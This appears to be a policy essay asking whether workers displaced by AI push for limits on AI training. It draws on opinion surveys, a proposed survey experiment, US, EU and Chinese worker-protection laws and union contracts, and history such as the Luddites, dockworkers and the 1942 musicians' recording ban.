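Workers threatened by automation have often blamed foreigners. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) review research on industrial robots and find that robots increased support for the far right and economic nationalism without producing a "rage against the machine". According to the studies they cite, AI has not produced one so far either. Workers continued to blame trade and immigration for their insecurity. Vandenbroeck describes a study by the political scientist Nicole Wu in which some Americans learned that robots threatened jobs. Republicans became markedly more hostile to immigrants, and Democrats turned against trade.

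The November 2023 survey found a similar pattern. Among Republicans, support for immigration restrictions averaged 4.0 out of 5, higher than for any other response, including retraining. But many Republicans wanted less immigration before they had heard of ChatGPT, and the published results compare only people who read about AI with people who read about offshoring. Without figures for people who read about neither, we can't tell how much of that support comes from AI. Wu's study is more informative because it measured a change.

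Politicians have practical reasons to encourage the shift. Deportations seldom require new laws, whereas retraining programs need legislation and money. A government can count the people it has deported and the tariffs it has collected. Voters also get angry at foreign workers more easily than at technological progress.

These policies could increase the use of AI. Immigration restrictions raise the cost of labor and trade restrictions put financial pressure on exposed industries, so both give employers more reason to automate. If the phone company can no longer send overflow calls to a cheap contractor abroad, the software becomes the cheapest alternative to its own agents, and the developer gains a customer.

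Blame shifting therefore contradicts the deployment argument's premise that voters direct their anger at the employer that adopted AI, but it supports the conclusion that training continues undisturbed. Borwein and colleagues give a reason why AI might change whom voters blame. Earlier automation mostly affected middle-skilled workers in routine jobs, but AI also threatens highly educated people, who more often hold liberal cultural views. A campaign against immigrants may not appeal to dismissed lawyers or programmers, and politicians who want their votes would then have to blame someone else.

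Elections have so far revealed little about how people vote after losing work to AI. Antoniades and colleagues studied US counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using job vacancies that mention AI. They estimate that where demand for AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, the Democratic vote share rose by an additional 3.4 percentage points. They attribute this to voters rewarding the governing party for a better local economy and to more educated workers moving in. These vacancies reflect jobs that AI created, so the study cannot show how a county would vote after losing call center jobs to AI.

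### The option that was missing

After reading about AI and jobs, respondents saw lists of policy options. No list included a limit on AI training, so the studies can't show that voters reject one.

One hypothetical call center agent most wants a pause in AI training, then a tax on automation, then retraining for workers. Another most wants the tax, then retraining, and strongly opposes a pause. If a survey offers only the tax and retraining, both choose the tax, and a larger sample would not show that they disagree about a pause. If the survey also offered something as vague as "regulating AI", the first agent would probably choose it, so its popularity may include some support for limits on AI training. It may equally come from people who were thinking about privacy or fake images.

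Vandenbroeck reproduces the claim that almost no one favors slowing the pace of AI itself. This claim needs better evidence. It appears after the summary of Wu's study, but that study was about robots, and the five policies offered to respondents did not include a slowdown.

Some surveys ask more directly about regulating AI developers. In September 2023, Vesely and Kim (2024, *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*) asked 1,434 people in Spain and 1,430 in Germany about "much stricter regulatory oversight over safety of commercial artificial intelligence research", and between 62 and 64 percent in each country were in favour. Respondents also estimated what share of workers in their own occupation AI would replace within ten years. Those who expected more replacement were slightly less likely to support oversight.

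This is the closest existing test of the opposite claim, that fear for jobs turns people against AI development, and the result goes against it. But the correlation was weak, at −0.16 in both countries, so expected job loss accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in support (0.16² ≈ 0.026). With other characteristics held constant, the relationship was only marginally significant in Spain. Vesely and Kim offer two explanations. People may think that safety rules make AI more trustworthy and so speed up its adoption, or they may want laws that deal with job losses directly and see safety rules as a distraction. The second explanation is what the deployment argument would predict. Neither survey varied the threat to jobs experimentally, so both explanations remain possible.

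*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety before innovation, and this preference was about as strong for the workplace as for warfare. People who considered AI risky in general were more supportive of regulation. Support did not differ by occupation, which would be surprising if threatened jobs were its main source. However, "safety" could mean many things in a workplace, and the proposals didn't specify what a developer would have to stop doing.

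Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 to ask more direct questions about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. They found broad support for regulation, and people who perceived greater risks from AI were more likely to support both measures. Their analysis relates the answers to perceived risk and to trust in government, companies and AI systems, but does not test whether people answer differently when their jobs are threatened.

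| Survey | Option closest to a training limit | What that option covered |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Stronger regulation of AI and social media | Privacy, data collection, face recognition |
| The 81 scenarios, in Vandenbroeck | Regulation of AI | Deployment |
| Borwein and colleagues | Regulating AI | Left to the respondent |
| Vesely and Kim | Much stricter safety oversight | Commercial AI research, without a cap or pause |
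| Lundgren and Tallberg | Putting safety before innovation | Workplace, policing and warfare |
| Bullock and colleagues | Slowing development or banning advanced AI | Development itself |

Only one of the surveys included limits on AI development as an option, and it did not vary a threat to jobs.

### Agreement and priority

When people are asked directly, many usually favour slowing AI development. The Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism* reports that more than 70 percent of Americans think AI is developing "too fast". That opinion is much weaker than a demand for a limit on training.

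Survey respondents can agree that jobs should be protected from AI without giving up cheaper services or a tax cut, and can agree with the next ten items as well. Politicians have far more reason to respond to priorities, which are things people would choose over others they want or would change their vote for. AI has ranked low as a priority. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, but notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest poll on the issues that matter most to Americans.

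Almost 43 percent of all respondents, about 4,900 people, said they would sign one of the Change.org petitions. Only 320 did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who said they would. Part of the drop was because the link appeared only at the end of the survey and led to a different website, so the petitions give only a rough idea of how often people who agree go on to act. More than half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which called for promoting AI as well as protecting workers.

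The wording of direct questions can also make the answers hard to interpret. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking of a new program at the office and may never have heard of a training run. A question about banning data centers large enough to train the most capable models would be clearer, because few companies need such a facility. Even then, a yes would not show whether the person was worried about jobs, electricity prices or human extinction, or whether they preferred the ban to worker retraining.

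### An experiment with training limits on the menu

A better experiment would randomise both the threat and the policy menu. Every respondent would read about a phone company that adopts a new AI model. Half would read that the company dismisses 50 of its 200 agents, and the other half that it keeps them all. Prices would be the same in both versions, since people react strongly to prices. A random half of each group would then see a menu that includes a training limit, such as a rule that developers need government permission to train any model more capable than today's best. The rest would see the same menu without the limit.

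The other options should be just as specific. They could include a rule that a person must approve each disconnection, a tax on automated jobs, wage insurance, retraining, and restrictions on immigration and trade. Each description should mention a drawback, and respondents should choose no more than two options, so that their answers show their priorities.

The important result is how much job loss changes support for each policy, not how popular each policy is overall. If the dismissals raised the share choosing the human-approval rule from 30 to 42 percent, but the share choosing the training limit only from 20 to 21 percent, the deployment argument would have good support. If the training limit rose from 20 to 30 percent instead, that would count against the argument. Comparing the two menus would also show which policies lose support when a training limit is offered. If most of the loss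 came from the human-approval rule, earlier surveys had probably counted some supporters of training limits as supporters of use restrictions.

About 1,100 people in each group would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent at the usual significance level. The groups in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues were more than twice that size.

The experiment could also test whether compensation reduces demand for a training limit, by telling a random subset of those who read about the dismissals that the government had already guaranteed the dismissed agents two years of wage insurance. If the deployment argument is right about compensation, support for a training limit would be lower in this group than among the other people who read about the dismissals. If support were the same or higher, that part of the argument would fail.

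Experiments that ask people to imagine losing their job to AI have limits, however they are designed. Antoniades and colleagues criticise them because the framing can strongly shape the answers. They point to Andrew Yang, whose 2020 presidential campaign centred on technological unemployment and won over few voters. Researchers could partly address this objection by giving the same menu to people who had recently lost work, including contractors and young applicants whom no employer had formally dismissed. They should also survey everyone again a few months later, because a preference that disappears within two months is unlikely to sustain a campaign for a new law.

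## What worker-protection laws and contracts on AI regulate

Surveys rarely included a limit on AI training among the answer choices, and legislators have seldom proposed one as a way to protect jobs. The job-related measures of 2025 and 2026 mostly regulate what employers must report, how they may dismiss workers, and which tasks a person must perform.

California now has some of the most detailed rules on AI at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on the subject on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the two Senate bills of the four, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. The federation's choice of bills is good evidence of what organised workers want, although it also reflects what the federation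 thought could pass.

| Measure | Status | Who must comply | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (US) | Introduced in both chambers | Public companies, federal agencies | End of each quarter |
| SB 951 (California) | Signed September 2026 | Employers with sites of 75 or more people | Mass layoff, relocation or closure due to automation |
| SB 947 (California) | Signed; applies from July 2027 | Employers | Use of software to discipline or dismiss |
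| AB 9581/SB 8706 (New York) | Awaiting signature in August 2026 | Public companies and firms with over 100 employees | Yearly report |
| AI Workforce Transition Act (New Jersey) | Proposed | Employers, state benefit system | AI-related layoff of 25 or more |
| Ban on AI replacing mental health workers (Illinois) | Enacted 2025 | Providers of care | AI used in place of a professional |
| Human-operator bills for trucks (several states) | Proposed | Trucking companies | Driverless operation |
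| FAIR News Act (New York) | Proposed | Employers of media workers | Training AI on workers' output |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | National laws due by December 2026 | Digital labour platforms | Suspending or closing a worker's account |

### Reports and layoff notices

The mildest measures only require employers to report information. One example is U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. It would give employers 30 days after each quarter to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled roles and retraining connected with AI, and the Department of Labor would publish the results. The requirement would initially apply to publicly traded companies and federal agencies, and might later extend to some private firms, according to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity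 Act* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to its labor committee. A bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

In a statement published by the Office of Senator Warner (2025), Hawley cited projections that AI could push unemployment to 10 or even 20 percent within five years. Quarterly statistics are a modest response to such projections. But according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 951, policymakers have no reliable data on when and where automation contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes.

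California already requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which means 50 or more employees at one site within 30 days. When automation is a substantial cause of the layoff, SB 951 requires the employer to also state how many jobs the automation affects, which functions the technology will take over, and what type of AI system is involved. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the final text.

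Suppose the phone company's 200 agents all work at one site. The company has to provide these details if it dismisses 50 of them in a month because software now answers their calls, but not if it dismisses 40 or leaves 50 posts empty as agents quit. The law therefore doesn't cover reduced hiring, the main form of displacement in the American payroll data.

According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier draft of the law would have required an employer that stopped hiring for a role because of AI to justify its use of the tool and identify the companies that developed, sold or leased it. The final law instead has a state agency study AI's effect on hiring and report by January 2028. Even the earlier draft put the duty on the employer and required nothing of the developers named in the notice.

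Other states have considered similar notices. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* lists bills in Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota, and describes a New Jersey proposal that would require 90 days' notice, with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected employee.

### Dismissal by software

Newsom had vetoed a broader version of SB 947 the year before. That bill also covered hiring and promotion, and HR Dive quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that successive drafts narrowed it further by changing "worker" to "employee", dropping a worker's right to sue for damages, and replacing the right to twelve months of one's own data with a right to a description of that data.

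The European Union's Platform Work Directive sets a comparable rule for delivery, ride-hailing and other platforms. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must comply regardless of who made its software.

Chinese law deals more directly with replacement. An employer can end a contract when a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had switched to AI for collecting map data and dismissed an employee who did that work. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and did not count as such a change, so the dismissal was unlawful. The ruling makes replacement more expensive for employers in similar cases, but it places no duty on the AI's developer.

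### SB 947 clause by clause

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) gives the enacted text, which is short enough to compare clause by clause with a frontier developer's work. Suppose a developer has an office in California and uses its own model to score its engineers' work.

The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output such as a score or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgment, and materially affects people. It defines an employer as anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions. Developing or selling a system does not make a company an employer under this definition. The law covers AI developers because they employ people, as other companies do.

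An employer also may not use a system to violate labor, safety or civil rights law, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it. The developer can comply by not using its model for these purposes, even if the model remains capable of them.

The central clause forbids an employer from relying solely on a system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the result, for example by reading personnel files, peer reviews or the employee's work. An employer that cannot corroborate the result may not use it. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says reviewers must provide their own evidence, but the text also lets them use the data the system used. Under this clause, a manager at the developer has to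 look at an engineer's code before dismissing the engineer over a low score.

The engineer must then receive a written notice in plain language and may ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The developer does not have to explain the model's parameters or the text used to train it.

The remaining clauses cover retaliation, enforcement and exemptions. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and courts can grant injunctions. Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The law exempts some aircraft and defense work under federal requirements, as well as workplaces whose union contract explicitly waives the law and offers other protection from algorithmic management.

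The developer could meet all these duties with a new personnel procedure, without changing its largest training run. If it also sold a scoring product to other employers, they might want a record of the data behind each score. The developer could add this record-keeping to the software around the model without retraining the model.

SB 947 also does little to stop displacement. If the phone company's managers decide that software can do the work of 50 agents and they cut those jobs, the law does not prevent it, since people made the decision. The law would probably apply if a program chose which 50 agents to dismiss.

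### Protected occupations and human operators

Some laws reserve work for people. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) describes bills to protect teachers, nurses, translators, court reporters, drivers and several other occupations. Illinois prohibits replacing mental health workers and community college faculty with AI, and Nevada has a similar law for mental health counselors in schools. Long Beach, California, limits the number of automated checkout counters. A Texas bill would have banned AI from replacing or supplementing teachers, and unions have sponsored bills requiring a human operator in autonomous commercial trucks.

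Other measures allow AI but require a person to make the decision. A 2024 California law lets only a licensed physician issue a final denial of health benefits, and dozens of states have introduced versions of it. Stronger versions would let nurses and media workers override the software without fear of discipline. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* describes a New York statute that requires state agencies to ensure that their use of AI does not displace public employees or override union contracts.

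These rules bind schools, clinics, shops, trucking companies and agencies. Laws in Oregon and California can affect a developer more directly, because they bar companies from advertising chatbots as licensed nurses or other health professionals. A developer that markets its own chatbot might train the model not to claim a nursing license. That would slightly change the model's behaviour but not limit the size of a training run or what the model can do.

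Legislators also pass rules that permit AI use rather than restrict it. Khan and Bernhardt found dozens of bills that would let companies deploy driverless vehicles, and others that authorised AI for translation or classroom use. Because these rules often leave workers out, unions may have to use their influence on one industry at a time.

### Bargaining over AI

Unions can also seek protection through contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reports that they are trying to negotiate safeguards while federal oversight remains lax. The best-known example is the agreement the Writers Guild of America won from Hollywood studios after its 2023 strike. A studio may not treat AI as a writer or require a writer to use it, and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. These duties apply when a studio produces a script, regardless of which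 company trained the model.

In the same agreement, the guild also reserved the right to argue that studios may not use writers' work to train AI. According to Khan and Bernhardt, New York's proposed FAIR News Act would require employers to get workers' consent and offer them a chance to bargain before training generative AI on their creative output. This would give workers some control over whether their work is used to build AI that could replace them.

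Such clauses restrict training data but do not cap or pause training. If a newsroom refuses consent for its articles, a frontier developer can still train on other text. If thousands of employers and publishers had to withhold their material, developers would have to pay more for data or accept weaker models in some fields. A few contracts in film and news are unlikely to have that effect.

### Compensation and taxes on displacement

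Besides the layoff notice, New Jersey's proposed AI Workforce Transition Act would provide 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits for people displaced by AI, an account to fund help with finding new work, and a tax credit of up to $750,000 for employers that adopt AI but keep their headcount, according to MultiState. A Minnesota bill would give affected employees 90 days of continued employment and wages, with access to retraining. MultiState describes no wage insurance bill.

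Two proposed taxes on AI displacement would have fallen on employers, not on AI firms. New York considered one, and a Mississippi bill would have charged employers with more than 50 staff up to $10,000 for each position that AI displaced. Neither gained much support in 2026.

### A count by stage

Khan and Bernhardt's guide at the UC Berkeley Labor Center covers more than 350 technology bills and laws that unions introduced or that directly affect workers. It is the broadest collection available for this purpose, but their account of it does not break the measures down by stage. They identify three main trends, all concerning the use of technology: limits on monitoring and algorithmic management, protection against automation, and rules that keep a human in charge.

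The table below sorts 26 US measures from the sources above by the main duty each imposes. It counts companion bills in two chambers as one measure, counts Connecticut's workforce legislation once, and leaves out groups of unnamed bills, such as those on trucks.

| Main duty | Stage | Measures | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and layoff notices | Job loss | 7 | 1 |
| Limits on automated management and surveillance | Adoption | 4 | 3 |
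| Protected occupations and human staffing | Mostly adoption | 8 | 7 |
| Taxes on displacement | Job loss | 2 | 0 |
| Studies and task forces | None directly | 4 | 1 |
| Consent before training on workers' output | Training data | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 26 | 12 |

Of the 26 measures, only the FAIR News Act is about training, and it has not become law. None of them limits compute or requires permission for a training run. At least two, the Oregon and California laws on advertising chatbots as health professionals, can bind developers that market their own products.

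European law has a stronger link to training. The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and task allocation as high-risk. Once the high-risk duties apply, providers of these systems will have to meet quality standards for their training data. The duties are mainly meant to prevent discrimination and other harm from bad decisions, not to preserve jobs. The provider is often a software vendor that has built its product on another company's model.

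### Why the duties fall on employers

Labor law sets out the duties employers owe their workers. To regulate dismissal by software, a legislator can add a chapter to the labor code, as California did, and assign enforcement to an agency that already handles complaints about employers. A limit on training would require an agency that can measure compute, inspect developers and judge what a model might do, none of which California's Labor Commissioner does.

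US law requires an employer to negotiate with its employees' union over wages, hours and working conditions. A call center union can therefore require the phone company to bargain, but not the developer of the phone company's software. Engineers who formed a union at a frontier developer could require that developer to bargain, though generally not over which products it makes.

The committee system encourages the same division. The Hawley–Warner bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labor, while other committees handle export controls and technology policy. A senator on the labor committee who wants to respond quickly to job losses can write a reporting bill without waiting for colleagues on those committees.

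State jurisdiction is a weaker explanation. States clearly have power over employers within their borders and may struggle to control training elsewhere, but California and New York have already passed safety laws for frontier developers. Federal pressure may even favour rules on compute. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) notes that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws listed data center infrastructure as an area the federal government should not preempt. A state that fears a federal lawsuit might therefore prefer a data center rule to a new duty on employers.

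The people who benefit from employment rules are also easy to identify. An employee who gets written notice of an automated dismissal knows which right to use, and a union can tell its members that it won that right. The beneficiaries of a training limit include people whose jobs a future model might have taken, and most of them would never know the limit had helped them. This gives politicians and union leaders more reason to work on employment rules, even if a training limit would save more jobs.

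Compliance duties follow a similar pattern outside labor law. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) finds that most state AI laws place obligations on businesses that use AI, not only on those that develop it. The firm advises such businesses, so it has a reason to emphasise their duties, but SB 947 and SB 951 fit its description.

### Testing the sample for selection

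Workplace bills mostly impose duties on employers, so a fairer test of whether the law binds AI developers looks at all AI laws. Brennen counts 159 AI laws and 37 data center laws that states enacted in 2025. By 1 July 2026, states had enacted another 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws. In 2025, California and New York required frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the Illinois legislature has since passed a bill that adds yearly audits.

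Frontier safety laws are so rare that the count of 26 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 12 enacted measures were drawn at random from the 2025 AI laws, we would expect about 0.15 frontier safety laws among them (12 × 2/159). There would most likely be none even if worries about jobs had no influence on what legislators regulate. The count shows that worker-protection laws have not reached training so far, but it is too small to show that concern about jobs steers legislators away from it.

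The frontier laws deal with critical risks and safety incidents, while the data center laws Brennen describes deal mainly with electricity prices, water, oversight and tax breaks. Connecticut passed an employment protection that applies to frontier developers, but it protects whistleblowers at those companies rather than other people's jobs from AI. None of these is a training limit that legislators adopted to save jobs. However, stated purposes can mislead, because a legislator who worries about jobs may find it easier to defend a data center rule by pointing to electricity bills.

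A sample of labor laws can also easily omit a law whose main subject is something else. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, listed no enacted laws under employment, although Epstein Becker Green reports that Connecticut had enacted rules on workplace AI and layoff disclosures. A sample of workplace bills would omit the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data center construction, even though its sponsors cite the threat to workers.

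Unions have taken positions on compute as well. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, union leaders criticised a White House proposal to speed up data center permits and its call for Congress to overturn state AI rules. Khan and Bernhardt want workers to have a say in which technologies companies develop, which they say will require regulating AI developers, among other strategies. But they call legal standards for employers the "bedrock", and most of the laws unions have won apply to employers.

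## What earlier campaigns against machines restricted

Before AI, workers who fought over machines usually complained to whoever had put the machines to use. Six campaigns, five of them about jobs or pay, give some idea of what such fights restrict. The sixth, European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops, had other motives but is the clearest case of limits on use reducing research.

| Campaign | Target | What the campaigners won | Development of the technology |
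|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Textile machines in workshops and mills | Some temporary pay rises | Continued |
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Threshing machines on farms | Fewer machines in use | Possibly slower in riot areas |
| West Coast ports, 1960 | Mechanised cargo handling | Guaranteed hours, benefits | Continued |
| East Coast ports, 2024–30 | Automated terminals and cranes | Some bans, staffing rules, higher pay | Continued |
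| US musicians, 1942–44 | The making of records | A levy for a musicians' fund | Continued |
| European GM crops, from the late 1990s | Approval and planting | Very little cultivation | Fell in Europe, continued elsewhere |

### Textile frames and threshing machines

The Luddites chose which machines to break partly by how their owners used them. The stocking frame was already more than two centuries old when Nottinghamshire knitters began breaking frames in 1811. They broke the frames of employers who paid below the customary rate or made cheap, inferior stockings, and often spared those of others. Yorkshire's cloth finishers objected more directly to new technology, because shearing frames did their work, but they too targeted the users, attacking mills that had installed the frames. By tradition, the Marsden smithy that made the frames also made the sledgehammers used to break them. Parliament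 made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, soldiers suppressed the movement, and textile production continued to mechanise.

Farm workers in southern and eastern England had more success in 1830. Threshing, or separating grain from husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

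In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 percent of the others. But farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared a riot, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil, which politics did not affect. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, though they had not had more unrest before.

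By this method, one extra threshing machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Poor records may explain much of the difference, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had a published advertisement mentioning one. The evidence that machines led to riots is more convincing than the estimate of how many. The link was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could more easily find other work.

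The state responded with troops and 252 death sentences. Even so, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the labourers had won more than other machine-breakers, because many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. That gain limited the use of existing machines. *Rage Against the Machines*, the 2017 discussion paper that preceded the published article, reported that patenting as well as adoption slowed for decades in the riot areas. If so, attacks on farmers' machines also discouraged inventors. However, the published version does not repeat the claim in its abstract or conclusions, and a comparison between areas cannot show whether inventors gave up or moved to a quieter county.

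### What dockworkers sold and what they kept

In 1960 the longshoremen's union on the US West Coast agreed to let employers mechanize in return for money. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. The employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected, for a total of $29 million.

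Part of the money went to guaranteeing longshoremen a set number of paid hours a week. The guarantee applied when the new methods reduced the work, but not when trade was slow, and covered only men who were already fully registered. Other money went to benefits such as early retirement. Employers still could not impose an excessive workload on an individual, and they had to keep at least four basic holdmen in a ship's hold if they brought machinery into it. If the union stopped work in breach of the deal, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund.

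A similar deal at the phone company would guarantee the 200 current agents their pay and let the company automate as they retired. Future applicants, the group whose losses are most visible in today's payroll data, would get nothing. They have no vote in the union, which makes such a deal easier to reach.

In the same year, East Coast dockworkers obtained a levy of up to a dollar per ton, which shipping lines paid on containerised cargo that union members had not packed or unpacked. The arbitrators allowed either side to seek a new rate if containers affected employment more or less than expected. USMX's *Master Contract*, the current agreement between East and Gulf Coast port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association, retains that royalty and adds others. AJOT (2023), a trade publication, credits mechanisation with helping West Coast ports gain from the growth of container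 traffic in the 1960s, and says that resistance to automation kept the other coasts from benefiting similarly. But trade with Asia was growing quickly and naturally favoured the Pacific ports, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of the unions' choices.

The East Coast contract for 2024 to 2030 restricts use much more tightly. It bans fully automated terminals, remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, and fully automated container-handling equipment, which it defines as equipment "devoid of human interaction". After a three-day strike, the union also won a rise in top hourly pay from $39 to $63, according to Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025).

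Other new technology has to wait for agreement on staffing. An employer must notify the union before buying the equipment, then negotiate locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee has another 30 days to settle any remaining disputes before they go to binding arbitration. The union can therefore delay a machine but cannot always stop it. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund.

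According to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*, the union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. It still agreed to let some yard cranes be operated remotely, with at least one operator per crane when ships and trucks are being served at the same time. Both sides also promised to research and use technology that makes operators more productive, including cameras, positioning sensors and controls that stop containers from swaying.

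These rules may influence what engineers develop. A crane maker that wants East Coast customers has reason to improve tools for human operators. But the contract doesn't stop it from selling more automated equipment to ports such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, which US port operators describe as ahead of their own.

### The musicians who stopped making records

Musicians came closer to halting production itself. On 1 August 1942, members of the American Federation of Musicians stopped making commercial records, which radio stations and jukeboxes were using in place of live performers. James Petrillo, the union's president, thought musicians were unusual because they made the recordings that put them out of work, whereas the iceman had not built the refrigerator. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), a history written for the union's New York local, describes this argument and what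 Petrillo had tried before the stoppage.

Petrillo had first sought to restrict how records were used. One idea was to press disc jockeys to destroy each record after a single play, and another was to label records for home use only. A 1940 court ruling ended that approach by establishing that radio stations could broadcast records they had bought, so the union moved to an earlier stage and turned to the record companies. This is a problem for the deployment argument, which assumes that remedies at the point of use are available and good enough to satisfy people.

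It could do so because record companies needed its members. But the companies also had ways to hold out. DownBeat (2022) describes marathon sessions in which Victor, Columbia and Decca built up stocks of recordings before the deadline, enough for about six months. The companies also reissued old records, including a Frank Sinatra song that had sold fewer than 8,000 copies in 1939 and now sold a million. Singers recorded with choirs instead of bands until Petrillo threatened further strikes.

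Decca settled first, in September 1943, because selling records was its only business. Newer firms with no old recordings to reissue, such as Capitol, also had to settle early, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. Victor and Columbia belonged to companies with profitable radio networks and held out until 11 November 1944. The settlement required record companies to pay a levy into a union fund. The rate was between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record, according to worldhistory.us, a popular history site.

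Mars reports that the fund collected about $4.5 million and paid wages to 45,000 musicians, or roughly $100 each, and he calls the strike an overwhelming success. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), a later article in the same union magazine, Allegro, adds that most of the money went to small-town part-timers who earned their living at something else. DownBeat concludes that the companies had fought Petrillo for nothing, since they gave in eventually, and adds that record sales rebounded and the industry soon absorbed the cost of the strike. The union had gained money, but employers continued to replace live performers with records.

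Recording technology improved throughout. According to *The 1942 AFM Recording Ban/Switch in Record Formats*, manufacturers had begun by the end of the war to use vinyl, which was tougher than shellac and could carry finer sound, and Columbia introduced the long-playing record in 1948. The strike was also not the only reason for the missing records. Indiana Public Media's *The 1942 Recording Ban and Today* (2007) cites the historian Scott DeVeaux's point that record companies were short of shellac during the war.

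The second recording ban is unusually good evidence that compensation can replace a demand to stop production. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which made the union-controlled fund illegal. Petrillo responded by announcing that none of the union's 225,000 members would record after 31 December, according to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Popular Music*. The ban lasted about a year and ended when the companies agreed to pay into a new, jointly managed fund. Television's growing use of recorded music was another grievance, so losing the levy was probably not the only cause. But a payment on every record sold also gave the union a reason to want more records made.

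### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe restricted GM crops for reasons other than jobs. Opponents worried about food safety, wild plants and the power of seed companies, and many consumers did not want the products. The restrictions took a market away from developers, and a strict rule on AI use could do the same to the companies that train models.

European Union governments approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. Approvals then resumed slowly. A 2015 law let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But European livestock farmers still import large amounts of GM soy for feed.

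GM research fell soon after approvals stopped. A 2003 review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that notifications of GM field trials had dropped by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. Of the companies and institutes it surveyed, 39 percent had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years, and the share was higher among private companies. Respondents blamed both uncertain regulation and an uncertain market.

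In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to North Carolina and cut 140 positions in Europe. It said that too few European consumers, farmers and politicians accepted the technology. BASF stopped developing crops intended only for Europe but kept working on crops for the Americas and Asia. A year later it also gave up seeking European approval for its modified potatoes.

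Lost sales explain only part of the decline in field trials. The trials also needed permission, and activists destroyed some of them. A ban on selling or planting alone would therefore have reduced trials by less. BASF's decision is better evidence for the effect of lost sales, because the company sorted its projects by where it expected to sell the results.

### When a lost market reduces research

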